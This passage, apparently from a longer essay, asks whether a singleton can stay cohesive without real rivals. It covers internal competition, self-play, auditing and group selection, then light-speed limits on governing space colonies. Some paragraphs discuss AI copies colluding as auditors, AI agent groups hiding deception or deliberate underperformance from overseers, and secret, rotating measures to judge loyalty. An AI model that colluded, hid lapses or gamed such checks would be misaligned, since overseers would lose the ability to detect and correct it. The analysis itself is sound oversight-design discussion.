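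This arrangement only requires each group to notice when the other has gone wrong and be willing to restore it, so neither has to be a perfect guardian. Like the custom of sharing food, it could recover from many small failures but not from one that affected most of its members at once. Its builders could estimate how large a failure it would survive by deliberately corrupting some planners, which would create opponents inside the singleton, and seeing whether the others noticed.

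## Can a singleton manufacture its own rivals?

Scipio Nasica is supposed to have wanted Rome to spare Carthage so that fear would keep the Romans disciplined. A singleton has no rival to spare, but it could organize competition among its own parts or against simulated opponents. But competition between groups favours cohesion inside each competing group. Here those groups are the singleton's departments, provinces or programs, so the competition may do nothing to hold the singleton as a whole together.

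### Two departments and one budget

Suppose the energy and transport departments of a world government compete for extra money. Each produces 100 units of output. Either can lend engineers to the other, which lowers the lender's output by 5 units and raises the borrower's by 15.

| Who lends engineers | Energy's output | Transport's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 200 |
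| Energy only | 95 | 115 | 210 |
| Both | 110 | 110 | 220 |

If the government gives the money to the department with the higher output, Energy does worse by lending, whatever Transport does. So neither department lends, and the total stays at 200. The competition might still make people in each department work harder, as it did for the orange pickers who worked in competing pairs. Each department would then become more cohesive while the government became less so.

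If the government instead judges both departments on total output, lending always raises a department's score by 10. But the two scores are then always equal, so neither department can beat the other. This shared target may work well, but it removes the rivalry.

Mixing the two rules doesn't help. Suppose a department's score is its own output plus g times the other's, where g is between 0 and 1. If the two outputs are x and y, the difference between the scores is

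(1 − g)(x − y)

so the department with the higher output wins for every value of g below 1.

A better rule would credit each department with everything it adds to the total. If only Energy lends, it gets credit for 110 units (its own 95 and the 15 it made possible), while Transport gets credit for 100, so Energy now wins by helping. Manufactured rivalry can therefore help the whole hold together, but only if the government can tell who caused the extra 15 units when Transport has an incentive to claim that it produced them alone.

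Heylighen and Campbell discuss suboptimization, the principle that getting the best result for each part doesn't usually give the best result for the whole. Trees in a forest, for example, grow taller to escape one another's shade. They end up with the same light as before but are more likely to blow over. The exception is parts that don't affect one another, since their results add up. A singleton could therefore safely let two hospitals on different continents compete, but they would have little occasion to help each other.

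Wilson makes a similar point with the board game Monopoly. If teams compete in a tournament to develop their property fastest, the members of each team have every reason to cooperate with each other but no reason to help other teams. A singleton that ran such a tournament among its provinces for generations might give each one the solidarity it would need to break away.

### Self-play

In self-play, a program improves by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the program so that the winning side's moves become more likely. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the program always has a well-matched rival. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. It knew only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and began by playing random moves. Within a day of training, it could beat the strongest existing program in each game.

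Researchers have since applied self-play to language models. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models on two-player language games and reports that their reasoning improved. Training against a fixed opponent failed, because a model can learn to exploit one strategy without getting better in general. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, divided the work between a proposer, which writes problems on a given topic, and a solver, which tries to answer them. The proposer earns a reward if a problem is neither too easy nor too hard. Models trained this way improved at multiplication, algebra and programming without any problems written by people. Work on self-play for reasoning continued with *WIST* (2026) and *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026).

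These results suggest that a singleton could avoid stagnation without real rivals. Tokugawa Japan let its guns fall behind because nobody could exploit the weakness, but a singleton could keep testing its defences against simulated invaders.

Self-play does much less to encourage loyalty, because the reward depends only on winning. *SPIRAL* uses zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two players have no reason to cooperate. Team games do allow cooperation. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, controlled a team of five characters. A setting called "team spirit" determined how much of each character's reward came from the team's average. Sharing rewards made it worthwhile for one character to sacrifice something for another, and developers could do the same on a task with no opponent.

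A singleton might also design a game about loyalty, in which one side offers bribes and the other, playing the singleton's officials, learns to refuse them. This could reveal weaknesses, but if one program played both sides, it would also become an expert at bribery. It might learn to refuse only the kinds of bribe that appear in the game.

### Internal markets

In an internal market, the divisions of an organization keep separate accounts and trade with one another. The organization expands the divisions that make money and closes those that don't. A world government could use an internal market to avoid planning everything centrally, which Heylighen and Campbell regard as an impossible computational problem.

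They also ask at what level competition should take place. Factory workers tend to cover for colleagues who do poor work, but some Japanese factories gave them a reason to correct one another by rewarding or fining the whole work group for the quality of its products. Heylighen and Campbell conclude that whole factories should compete against each other. Cooperatives and profit-sharing firms have tried something like this without much success, though they faced powerful companies that sometimes cut prices below cost to destroy them.

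Campbell had earlier worked out the conditions under which selection among firms would favour efficient ones. It would need many firms, with few people moving between them. When executives do move, it should be because their old company did well, not because they have a personal reputation for bold changes. Under these conditions, firms remain different from one another, and people can get ahead mainly by helping their firm.

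The same conditions would be dangerous inside a singleton. People who have worked in several provinces know and trust colleagues in each, and these friendships help hold the singleton together. A singleton that stopped people from moving between provinces would make selection among them more effective but also make a split more likely.

The American retailer Sears is a well-known warning about internal markets. In 2008 Edward Lampert, the investor who controlled it, divided the company into dozens of units with their own managers and accounts. Ten years later it filed for bankruptcy. The units had reason to protect their own profits at the company's expense, just as the energy and transport departments do. But the decline has other explanations. Steve Hoch, a marketing professor quoted in Fortune (2011), thought Lampert had treated Sears and Kmart as property investments when they were weak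 retailers that had to grow to survive. He said Lampert had raised prices and cut spending to increase current profits. Since Sears did this while it was running the internal market, we can't tell from its failure how much harm the internal market did.

Sears also had outside competitors, which took its customers. If an internal market did similar damage to a singleton, its subjects would have no competitor to turn to, so the arrangement could last much longer.

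### Parts that oppose one another

The parts of a government can also act as rivals by watching and obstructing one another. James Madison defended this idea in *The Federalist* in 1788, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He wanted the officials in each branch to have both the power and a personal motive to resist the other branches. A legislature that blocks an illegal decree protects its own authority, and the public benefits as a side effect. Madison's scheme needs no foreign enemy, and it avoids part of the level problem because officials don't have to care about the whole to protect it.

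But the branches must remain separate in practice. If the same party controls the legislature and the presidency, legislators may gain more by protecting the president than by restraining him. Madison wrote that the primary control on the government is its dependence on the people, and he treated the rivalry between branches as an extra precaution.

Auditors and internal critics have a similar purpose and similar problems. Heylighen and Campbell say that colleagues in the same laboratory make most discoveries of scientific fraud, but that other colleagues often treat the whistleblower cruelly. They suggest routinely requiring a minority report, so that criticism no longer looks like betrayal. They add that rituals in which staff criticize their superiors have not lasted, because a superior can retaliate later. Keeping the critics anonymous prevents this but invites malicious accusations.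 An AI singleton could instead start a new critic for each inspection and delete it after it had reported, so that there would be nobody left to punish or reward.

Auditors may also collude with the people they audit. Suppose an official steals 100 and an auditor would earn a bonus of 20 for reporting it. The official can offer the auditor 50, and both will be better off than if the auditor had reported the theft. If five auditors could each earn the bonus, the official would have to pay more than 100 to silence all of them, and would lose money on the theft. But the bonuses would also tempt the auditors to report thefts that never happened.

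Copies of one AI might collude without bribes. If they all had the same slightly wrong goal, an auditor would have no reason to report another copy for pursuing it. A singleton could reduce this risk by using differently trained auditors, as in the joint inspection teams that Shulman proposed.

### Choosing among groups

A singleton could also imitate selection between groups by comparing its parts and multiplying the best. The clearest evidence that deliberate selection can do this comes from hens. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir describes housing each family of hens, the daughters of one male, in its own cage and keeping or rejecting the family as a whole. Between the second and sixth generations, annual deaths fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same rate as among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237.

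Most of that increase came from hens living longer. They survived an average of 348 days instead of 169, which would have raised production to about 181 eggs even if they had laid no faster. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a chooser can breed animals that don't harm one another than that it can breed animals that sacrifice for others.

Wilson says that the bullying hens descended from the most productive hen in each group. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe a different comparison, which used a commercial line that breeders had selected for about 20 more years by measuring hens in single-bird cages. These hens laid more eggs than the group-selected ones when housed alone. When the researchers put them in cages of 12 without trimming their beaks, 89% were dead by 58 weeks of age, compared with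 54% of an unselected line and 20% of the group-selected line. A singleton could make the same mistake by testing copies of an AI alone and making more of those that score best.

Breeders can sometimes select against aggression without choosing whole groups. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, ranked quail individually by their estimated genetic merit for weight, counting birds that died early as weighing nothing. Some quail lived in cages of 16 relatives and others in cages of 16 from different families. In the family cages, weight rose by 1.30 g per round of selection and 6.6% of birds died. In the mixed cages, weight rose by only 0.13 g per round and 8.5% died. A quail that attacked its relatives lowered its own family's results, so selection worked against aggression.

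Muir and colleagues calculated that giving the group's performance only 20% of the weight would achieve nearly the best possible result. This works for quail because each bird also competes against birds in other cages, so it can rise in the ranking when its cage mates do well. It doesn't work for the two departments, because Energy's only competitor is the department it would be helping.

The wire between cages also mattered because it kept families in different cages from pecking one another, so the farm's output was just the sum of what each cage produced. If provinces share rivers, computers or an army, a singleton can't assume that the most productive province is good for the rest.

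A chooser can select among groups that start out almost identical. Wilson and his student William Swenson grew plants in sterilized soil with six grams of living soil added from one well-mixed source. After 35 days, they took soil from under the largest plants and used it to start the next round, always with seeds from the same stock. Over repeated rounds, the soil communities produced larger plants. The first samples were nearly the same, but small differences grew as the microbes interacted. Teams of nearly identical AI systems might similarly diverge enough for a singleton to select among them.

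Wilson's plan to select practices for the good of the whole planet would work similarly, with each region checking that a policy suited local conditions before copying it. Unlike a contest for money, this could give the region that originated a good policy no advantage over those that copied it, so no region would be rewarded for another's failure. But regions might put less effort into policies whose benefits they had to share.

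An informal suggestion from 2025 is to have separate groups of AI agents compete on safety as well as performance, and to make more copies of the group that does better. Agents might then stop one another from deceiving people or underperforming on purpose. However, a group that loses points when someone discovers a lapse has a reason to hide it, like the factory workers who covered for their colleagues. The suggestion also includes permanent group identities, which would strengthen this loyalty. Occasionally moving agents between groups would weaken it, but would also make the groups more alike, leaving fewer differences for selection to act on.

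Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, tracks such effects by extending the Price equation to firms that contain both people and AI agents. One term measures selection between firms, and separate terms measure selection among the people and among the AI agents inside them. Further terms cover cases where the success of one kind of member depends on the performance of the other. For a singleton with competing departments, the same calculation could show whether cheating AI agents were spreading inside departments even as the best departments grew. It could also show whether the departments helped one another, but only if the measure of performance included that help.

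### An ecology of societies

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain "an internal ecology of different societies" and regional diversity. He proposes this to protect against stagnation and misrule, not to keep the singleton united. This diversity could restore several safeguards that a world of many states provides, such as emigration and the example of richer neighbours.

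This would also answer part of Hanson's worry about cultural drift, since regions with harmful customs could copy more successful ones. But the regions would have to be free to differ on things that mattered. If the central government required the same schooling everywhere, for example, no region could show that another kind worked better. The regions also couldn't test alternatives to the central government, because they would all live under the same one.

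Diversity also makes it easier for regions to break away, because a region that runs its own economy and educates its own officials is better prepared for independence. The shoguns allowed their domains this kind of variety and eventually lost to two of them. A singleton could let its regions differ in laws and customs while keeping all the weapons at the centre. This would make rebellion harder but would leave the regions with little protection against the centre itself.

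### What the losers must lose

Muir and colleagues say in the quail paper that selection between groups works best when groups are small, consist of close relatives and rarely exchange members, and when survivors of a failed group don't breed in new ones. They also note that inbreeding is a drawback for breeders. Keeping only a few families discards useful genes along with harmful ones. A singleton that copied only its best department everywhere would similarly lose skills it might need later.

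Governments often prefer to rescue groups that fail, and rescues can cancel the effect of competition. In the earlier example of two groups with 80% and 20% cooperators, cooperators became more common overall because the more cooperative group had more offspring. If a central authority made up more than about 55% of that difference in offspring, the cooperators' overall share would fall instead. The more cooperative group would still have more offspring each round, but not enough to offset the gains from cheating inside both groups.

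Making failure final is harder with provinces than with hens, because a province that expects the government to dissolve it may fight. The singleton could make a milder threat, such as replacing provincial governors. This would give the governors a reason to work harder, but would not remove the habits of everyone below them.

Manufactured rivalry will not discipline the people at the top unless they can also lose. A ruler who organizes contests between departments keeps his position whoever wins, and a simulated invader can't depose him. Elections are the most familiar solution. Parties compete to run the same state, and the losers give up office without the state breaking apart, so a singleton can have competition at its highest level without a second singleton. Heylighen and Campbell question how well elections work in large societies, where voters mostly rely on short television clips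 and have little direct knowledge of the candidates. Elections also work only while the losers believe they will have another chance.

### Who judges the contest

Even an honest contest is useless if the judge can't tell who deserves to win. AlphaZero's games could be judged reliably because the rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, and no program can change them. Muir could also judge hens reliably by counting eggs and deaths, because the hens couldn't fake either. Loyalty is much harder to measure. Heylighen and Campbell observe that management statistics lose their validity once employees believe the figures affect their careers. A governor whose job depended on keeping corruption low might stop recording it.

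Chen and colleagues show how a judge can fail even without corruption. They have no answer key, so they reward the solver for giving the answer that most of its attempts agree on. Suppose the solver makes nine attempts, each with a 60% chance of being right, and all its wrong answers are the same. The majority is then right 73% of the time. If the chance per attempt is 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time, and training usually rewards the mistake. A singleton whose parts judged one another's loyalty by majority opinion would have the same problem if most of them had already drifted.

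The judge could instead be a program that the singleton regularly restored from a master copy. This would keep the judge's standards from drifting, but the departments would still learn what the judge failed to notice. To prevent this, the singleton could keep some of its measures secret and change them often, as examiners change the questions each year. The people or programs that knew the next set of measures could then sell that information to the departments.

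## Distance, light-speed delay and the return of rivals

A singleton that settles other planets may acquire real rivals without setting up any contest. By Bostrom's definition, a world government is not a singleton if independent colonies exist within reach of Earth. A Mars colony that obeyed the same agency as everyone else would still be part of the singleton, but colonies might become independent because the agency is too far away to keep them loyal.

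### The time it takes to correct a colony

A singleton can keep a distant colony only if it can detect and correct divergence faster than the divergence grows. Suppose inspectors notice a disloyal faction when it makes up 1% of a colony, its share doubles every year, and it becomes unstoppable at 50%. It will reach that point in 5.6 years. If the inspectors need instructions from home, their report and the reply must arrive within that time, and neither can travel faster than light.

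The table's third column shows how long the wait for a reply would seem to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's. The last column shows the shortest doubling time at which the reply would still arrive before the faction reached 50%.

| Distance | Wait for a reply | Wait for the faster mind | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars at its farthest | 45 minutes | 1 month | 8 minutes |
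| Earth to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system | 8.7 years | 8,700 years | 1.5 years |
| Across our galaxy | 200,000 years | 200 million years | 35,000 years |

The one-way delays are half as long, at 22 minutes, 4.4 years and about 100,000 years. When Mars is closest to Earth, its one-way delay is about three minutes. Instructions could reach Mars in plenty of time, but a reply to Alpha Centauri would arrive three years after the faction had taken over.

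The delay is much longer if the colony needs troops as well as instructions. A request for help from Alpha Centauri would take four years to arrive, and ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 44 years to get there. The troops would arrive in time only if the faction took at least eight and a half years to double.

Fast minds would make even Mars hard to control. If a faction's members thought and organized 1,000 times faster than people, and the faction doubled once per subjective year, it would double every nine hours and take over in two days. A message from Earth could still arrive in time, but a ship that took seven months could not. To hold Mars, a singleton might have to limit how fast the inhabitants could think, or station reliable enforcers there in advance.

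### Regions that can never exchange signals

Over much greater distances, some messages would never arrive. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and according to the standard model of cosmology the expansion will keep accelerating. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that a signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light-years. That region contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them pass out of reach every year. We can still see many galaxies beyond the limit because their light left them long ago. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), they include most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field.

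In about 150 billion years, light will no longer be able to cross from our group of 55 galaxies to its nearest neighbour. Other groups will become isolated at around the same time. Ord calls the period before this the era of connection and the period after it the era of isolation. Gravity holds each group together, so cosmic expansion would never cut off a singleton from its colonies if it stayed within our group.

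A singleton that spread further would lose contact with many colonies much sooner. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the 16.5 billion light-years as a budget. Travel to a new colony uses up part of it, and each message between the colony and home uses up more. If settlers expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, the share of the final territory that can exchange at least n successive messages with home is

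1/(1 + vn)³

One message is enough for a colony to report a problem, but correcting the problem from home takes at least two.

| Speed of expansion | Colonies that can report home | Colonies that can report and get a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 75% | 58% |
| 50% of light speed | 30% | 13% |
| Close to light speed | 13% | 4% |

These figures assume that the colony sends its report as soon as the settlers arrive. If goals drift a billion years later, even fewer colonies will be able to get help. A colony in the nearest large galaxy outside our group, six million light-years away, could exchange about 2,770 messages with home before the expansion of the universe cut it off. It would have many chances to receive corrections, but each would arrive at least 12 million years after the colony asked for it.

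The limits hold only if the standard model is right. Ord explains that if dark energy, which drives the acceleration, turned out to behave very differently, there might be no limit to how many galaxies a signal could reach. The delays inside a galaxy would remain, because they depend only on the speed of light.

### Why colonies might become enemies

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale settlement of space would make a catastrophe for humanity more likely. He warns, among other things, that technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. His warning applies mainly to a solar system of independent powers, and a singleton that kept control of every asteroid base could avoid the danger. Light crosses the region of the planets in hours, so delay would not prevent a singleton from policing it.

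Deudney's work inspired a 2018 article in which the philosopher Émile Torres extended the argument to other stars. In a shorter 2018 essay on the same theme, *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, Torres expects each new planet to produce new species, as islands do on Earth. Settlers would also alter their own bodies and brains, and would develop their own languages, religions and governments.

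John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) explains why Torres expects this diversity to lead to war. Hobbes thought that people without a common ruler fight over resources, out of fear and for reputation, and that only a powerful state can stop them. Torres argues that no state could rule colonies around different stars. The colonists would be too different and too far apart, and their weapons would be too destructive for threats of retaliation to keep the peace. Trade and democracy seem to reduce wars between countries on Earth, but Torres sees no guarantee that colonies would trade or be democratic. Torres therefore wants humanity to delay settling space for as long as possible.

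Danaher thinks isolation would make war less likely. Colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about, and he asks why he should care what his neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. He also objects that people who give great weight to far-fetched dangers are the ones most likely to strike first. His argument about isolation is persuasive for colonies that want nothing from one another, but it would not apply to two that both wanted the unclaimed star between them.

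Strong defences could also keep separated colonies at peace. An invader has to bring its army across light-years, while the defenders can use everything around their own star. But destroying a planet might be easier than conquering it. A one-tonne projectile at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3,300 megatons of TNT. If someone fired it from Alpha Centauri, the defenders could have more than four years' warning, because the light from the launch would arrive first. At 99% of the speed of light, they would have about 16 days. Nobody knows whether defenders could stop such weapons, but colonies spread across many habitats would be harder to wipe out than those on a single planet.

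Neither isolation nor strong defences would keep the singleton together. Danaher disputes that separate colonies would fight, but he doesn't dispute that they would separate. If defences were so strong that no colony could conquer another, the home government couldn't reconquer a colony that had declared independence. The colonies might live in peace for millions of years without a common government.

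### Selection for the fastest settlers

Colonies could also diverge because the race for new stars favours some kinds of settler over others. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of settlers that spreads from star to star. He assumes that the settlers' values vary or can change, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled stars, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. Eventually, in the model, the front of the wave consists only of settlers who travel at the highest speed they can sustain, whatever their ancestors wanted.

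Hanson explains why settlers at the front must give up all their growth for speed. If they could regularly multiply, some of them could give up part of that growth to move faster and become the new front. This continues until there is no growth left to give up. At that point, on average, only one of the ships a colony launches survives to found another colony.

Loyalty to a distant government could easily be one of the things settlers give up. Suppose each colony takes 80 years to build new ships, which then fly for 20 years to the next star. One lineage adds a ten-year inspection before every launch, and another skips it. After ten stages, the second lineage is 100 years ahead and can claim every star they both want. A colony 1,000 light-years from home would lose 2,000 years at a single stop if it waited for permission to launch.

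But loyal settlers could often avoid this disadvantage. They could carry out the inspection during the 20-year flight, when it would cause no delay. They could also hurry now and pursue the founders' goals later, since a star will usually still be shining a million years after they claim it. Selection for speed would eliminate loyalty only if loyalty slowed settlers down in some way that planning couldn't fix.

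The strength of selection also depends on the number of stages. Anders Sandberg (2018) points out in *Space races* that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to act on, whereas long-range settlement needs few. Crossing the galaxy in steps of ten light-years would take 10,000 generations. In the earlier example of cheating, a type with a 1% advantage needed only 1,400 generations to grow from one in a million to half the population. If ships flew straight from one home system to every target, there would be one generation and almost no selection.

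Selection also requires differences between settlers. In an email discussion of his model, Hanson wrote that it was unclear how much the colonizers would mutate. If a singleton launched nearly perfect copies of one program and every copy followed the same rules, no faster lineage would appear for selection to favour.

### Holding together without messages

Copies might not need to communicate. Two programs with the same goals and way of reasoning will make the same decision if they face the same facts. Before its settlers left, a singleton could give them rules for dividing up new stars, and each could work out what the others would do. This is close to Bostrom's suggestion that shared values can be enough to form a singleton.

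The settlers would face different facts, which could bring them into conflict. One colony might discover intelligent life and decide to protect it, while another had already classified similar creatures as a resource. Even if both had applied their goals correctly to what they knew, they would need to talk to settle the matter, and one might act before a message arrived. The singleton could reduce such conflicts by making its rules stricter, but the colonies would then make more mistakes in situations it had not foreseen.

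Having more colonies also makes a failure somewhere more likely. In the earlier calculation, a file with five copies lasted an average of 11 trillion years before independent faults defeated error correction. With five copies in each of 20 billion galaxies, a failure would happen somewhere about every 600 years. Seven copies per galaxy would extend this to about 160 million years. Error correction can therefore keep up with expansion if the safeguards improve as the number of colonies grows, but shared faults would remain.

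A singleton could also send enforcers with the settlers. Inspectors who live in the colony and already have authority to act don't have to wait 8.7 years for a reply, so they could stop the faction in the earlier example while it was still small. In an email exchange with Hanson, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. Hanson replied that the resources needed to catch settlers who have got ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead. If each extra generation of lead multiplied the resources needed by ten, catching settlers three generations ahead would take 1,000 times as much, so enforcement would have to start before launch.

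The enforcers would also be far from home, and if they changed sides, nobody could correct them quickly. Neighbouring colonies could check one another instead. In a settled part of the galaxy, the nearest colony might be five light-years away even if the capital was 50,000 away, so a neighbour could send help much sooner than the capital could.

However, neighbours might not notice gradual changes. If each colony tolerated a 1% difference from the next, colonies 100 steps apart could have almost nothing in common, even though no two neighbours had ever quarrelled. Swiss wood ants show a similar pattern, since their aggression rises gradually with distance. The agent's colonies could avoid this by each carrying a copy of the original goals from home and comparing themselves with that copy, using their neighbours only to help check for changes.

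### Forbidding settlement

The simplest way for a singleton to avoid distant rivals is to forbid settlement. Bostrom says one advantage of a singleton is that it could prevent a wasteful race for space, and he cites Hanson's model as a prediction of what would happen without one. In Hanson (2008), our descendants' behaviour likewise depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. He observes that animals and tribes coordinate only locally and compete on larger scales. He has since described a choice between central control and expansion, because a government that allows distant colonies may never regain control over them.

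A state with rivals would find it hard to choose control, since its competitors could take the stars and eventually overpower it. A singleton could choose control safely as long as no alien civilization was competing for the same stars. It could also postpone the choice and use the time to test its settlers and enforcers before launching any of them. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting ten million years about 0.2%.

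A permanent ban would do much more harm. If humanity never left its own group of galaxies, it would give up more than 99.9999% of the galaxies it could have reached. If it never left Earth, a single disaster could destroy everything. The ban would also have to stop every ship, because a single one that could copy itself might start a rival civilization.

A singleton might compromise by allowing settlement only up to some boundary. Olson considers a superintelligence that cares only about its home and uses distant colonies to supply or protect it. It would have no reason to found colonies too far away to ever signal back. But he notes that stopping there requires very close agreement on values over cosmic distances and times, whereas expansion could continue even if values drifted, as long as each colony found some reason of its own to settle the next galaxy. The limit is therefore fragile,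 since a single colony near the boundary could break it by deciding once to expand.

### When competition between groups returns

If colonies become independent and can affect one another, competition between groups returns. The between-group term in the Price equation could then be nonzero, even if the colonies never fought. A colony whose members worked well together might build ships sooner and claim more nearby stars. Colonies that fell apart might lose territory to more cohesive neighbours, and fear of such neighbours might unite a colony's inhabitants and restrain its rulers.

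Each colony might therefore become more cohesive than the singleton had been, but the singleton would be gone, and competition would not favour the singleton's goals. A cohesive colony could pursue something the founders would have hated, and at the front of Hanson's wave the most successful colonies would be those that cooperated best at moving on quickly. The founders could not accept this result, though someone who cares only that some cohesive groups exist could.

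Wei Dai suggested to Hanson that if large regions competed, the pressure for speed might apply only at their borders. Hanson doubted that the interior would escape this pressure for long, but said someone would need to build a model to find out. If Dai is right, colonies deep inside a large region would be much like the secure interior of an empire in Turchin's theory.

Competition helps more when rivals can respond quickly. Suppose a neighbour five light-years away sees that cooperation in a colony is breaking down and sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light. They arrive 55 years after the first signs appeared. In the earlier example of cheating among people who learn only from their parents, cooperators took 600 years to fall from half the population to less than a tenth, so the neighbour could replace the colony well before cooperation collapsed. At 55 light-years, the response would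 take about 600 years, and the neighbour would arrive after most of the decline had happened.

Rulers would feel less pressure than this suggests. A ruler who stole from a colony's treasury at age 50 could expect to die before a fleet arrived from five light-years away. A ruler who expected to live for thousands of years, such as an AI system, would have more reason to worry.

Minds that ran 1,000 times faster than people would go through the same 600 years of decay in about seven months. No rival from another star could respond in time, and its own colony might also have decayed before its ships arrived. Colonies of such minds could be too far apart to govern one another or keep one another cohesive.

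In the era of isolation, a group of galaxies would have no rivals outside it. If one agency ruled the whole group, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and the question of whether it could hold together without rivals would arise again.

Isolation would at least stop failures from spreading, as Ord observes. If the 20 billion reachable galaxies ended up in groups about the size of ours, there would be roughly 360 million groups. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping the founders' goals, and those chances were independent, about 360,000 would probably succeed. But if they all ran copies of one flawed program, they might all fail in the same way, and none could warn the others.
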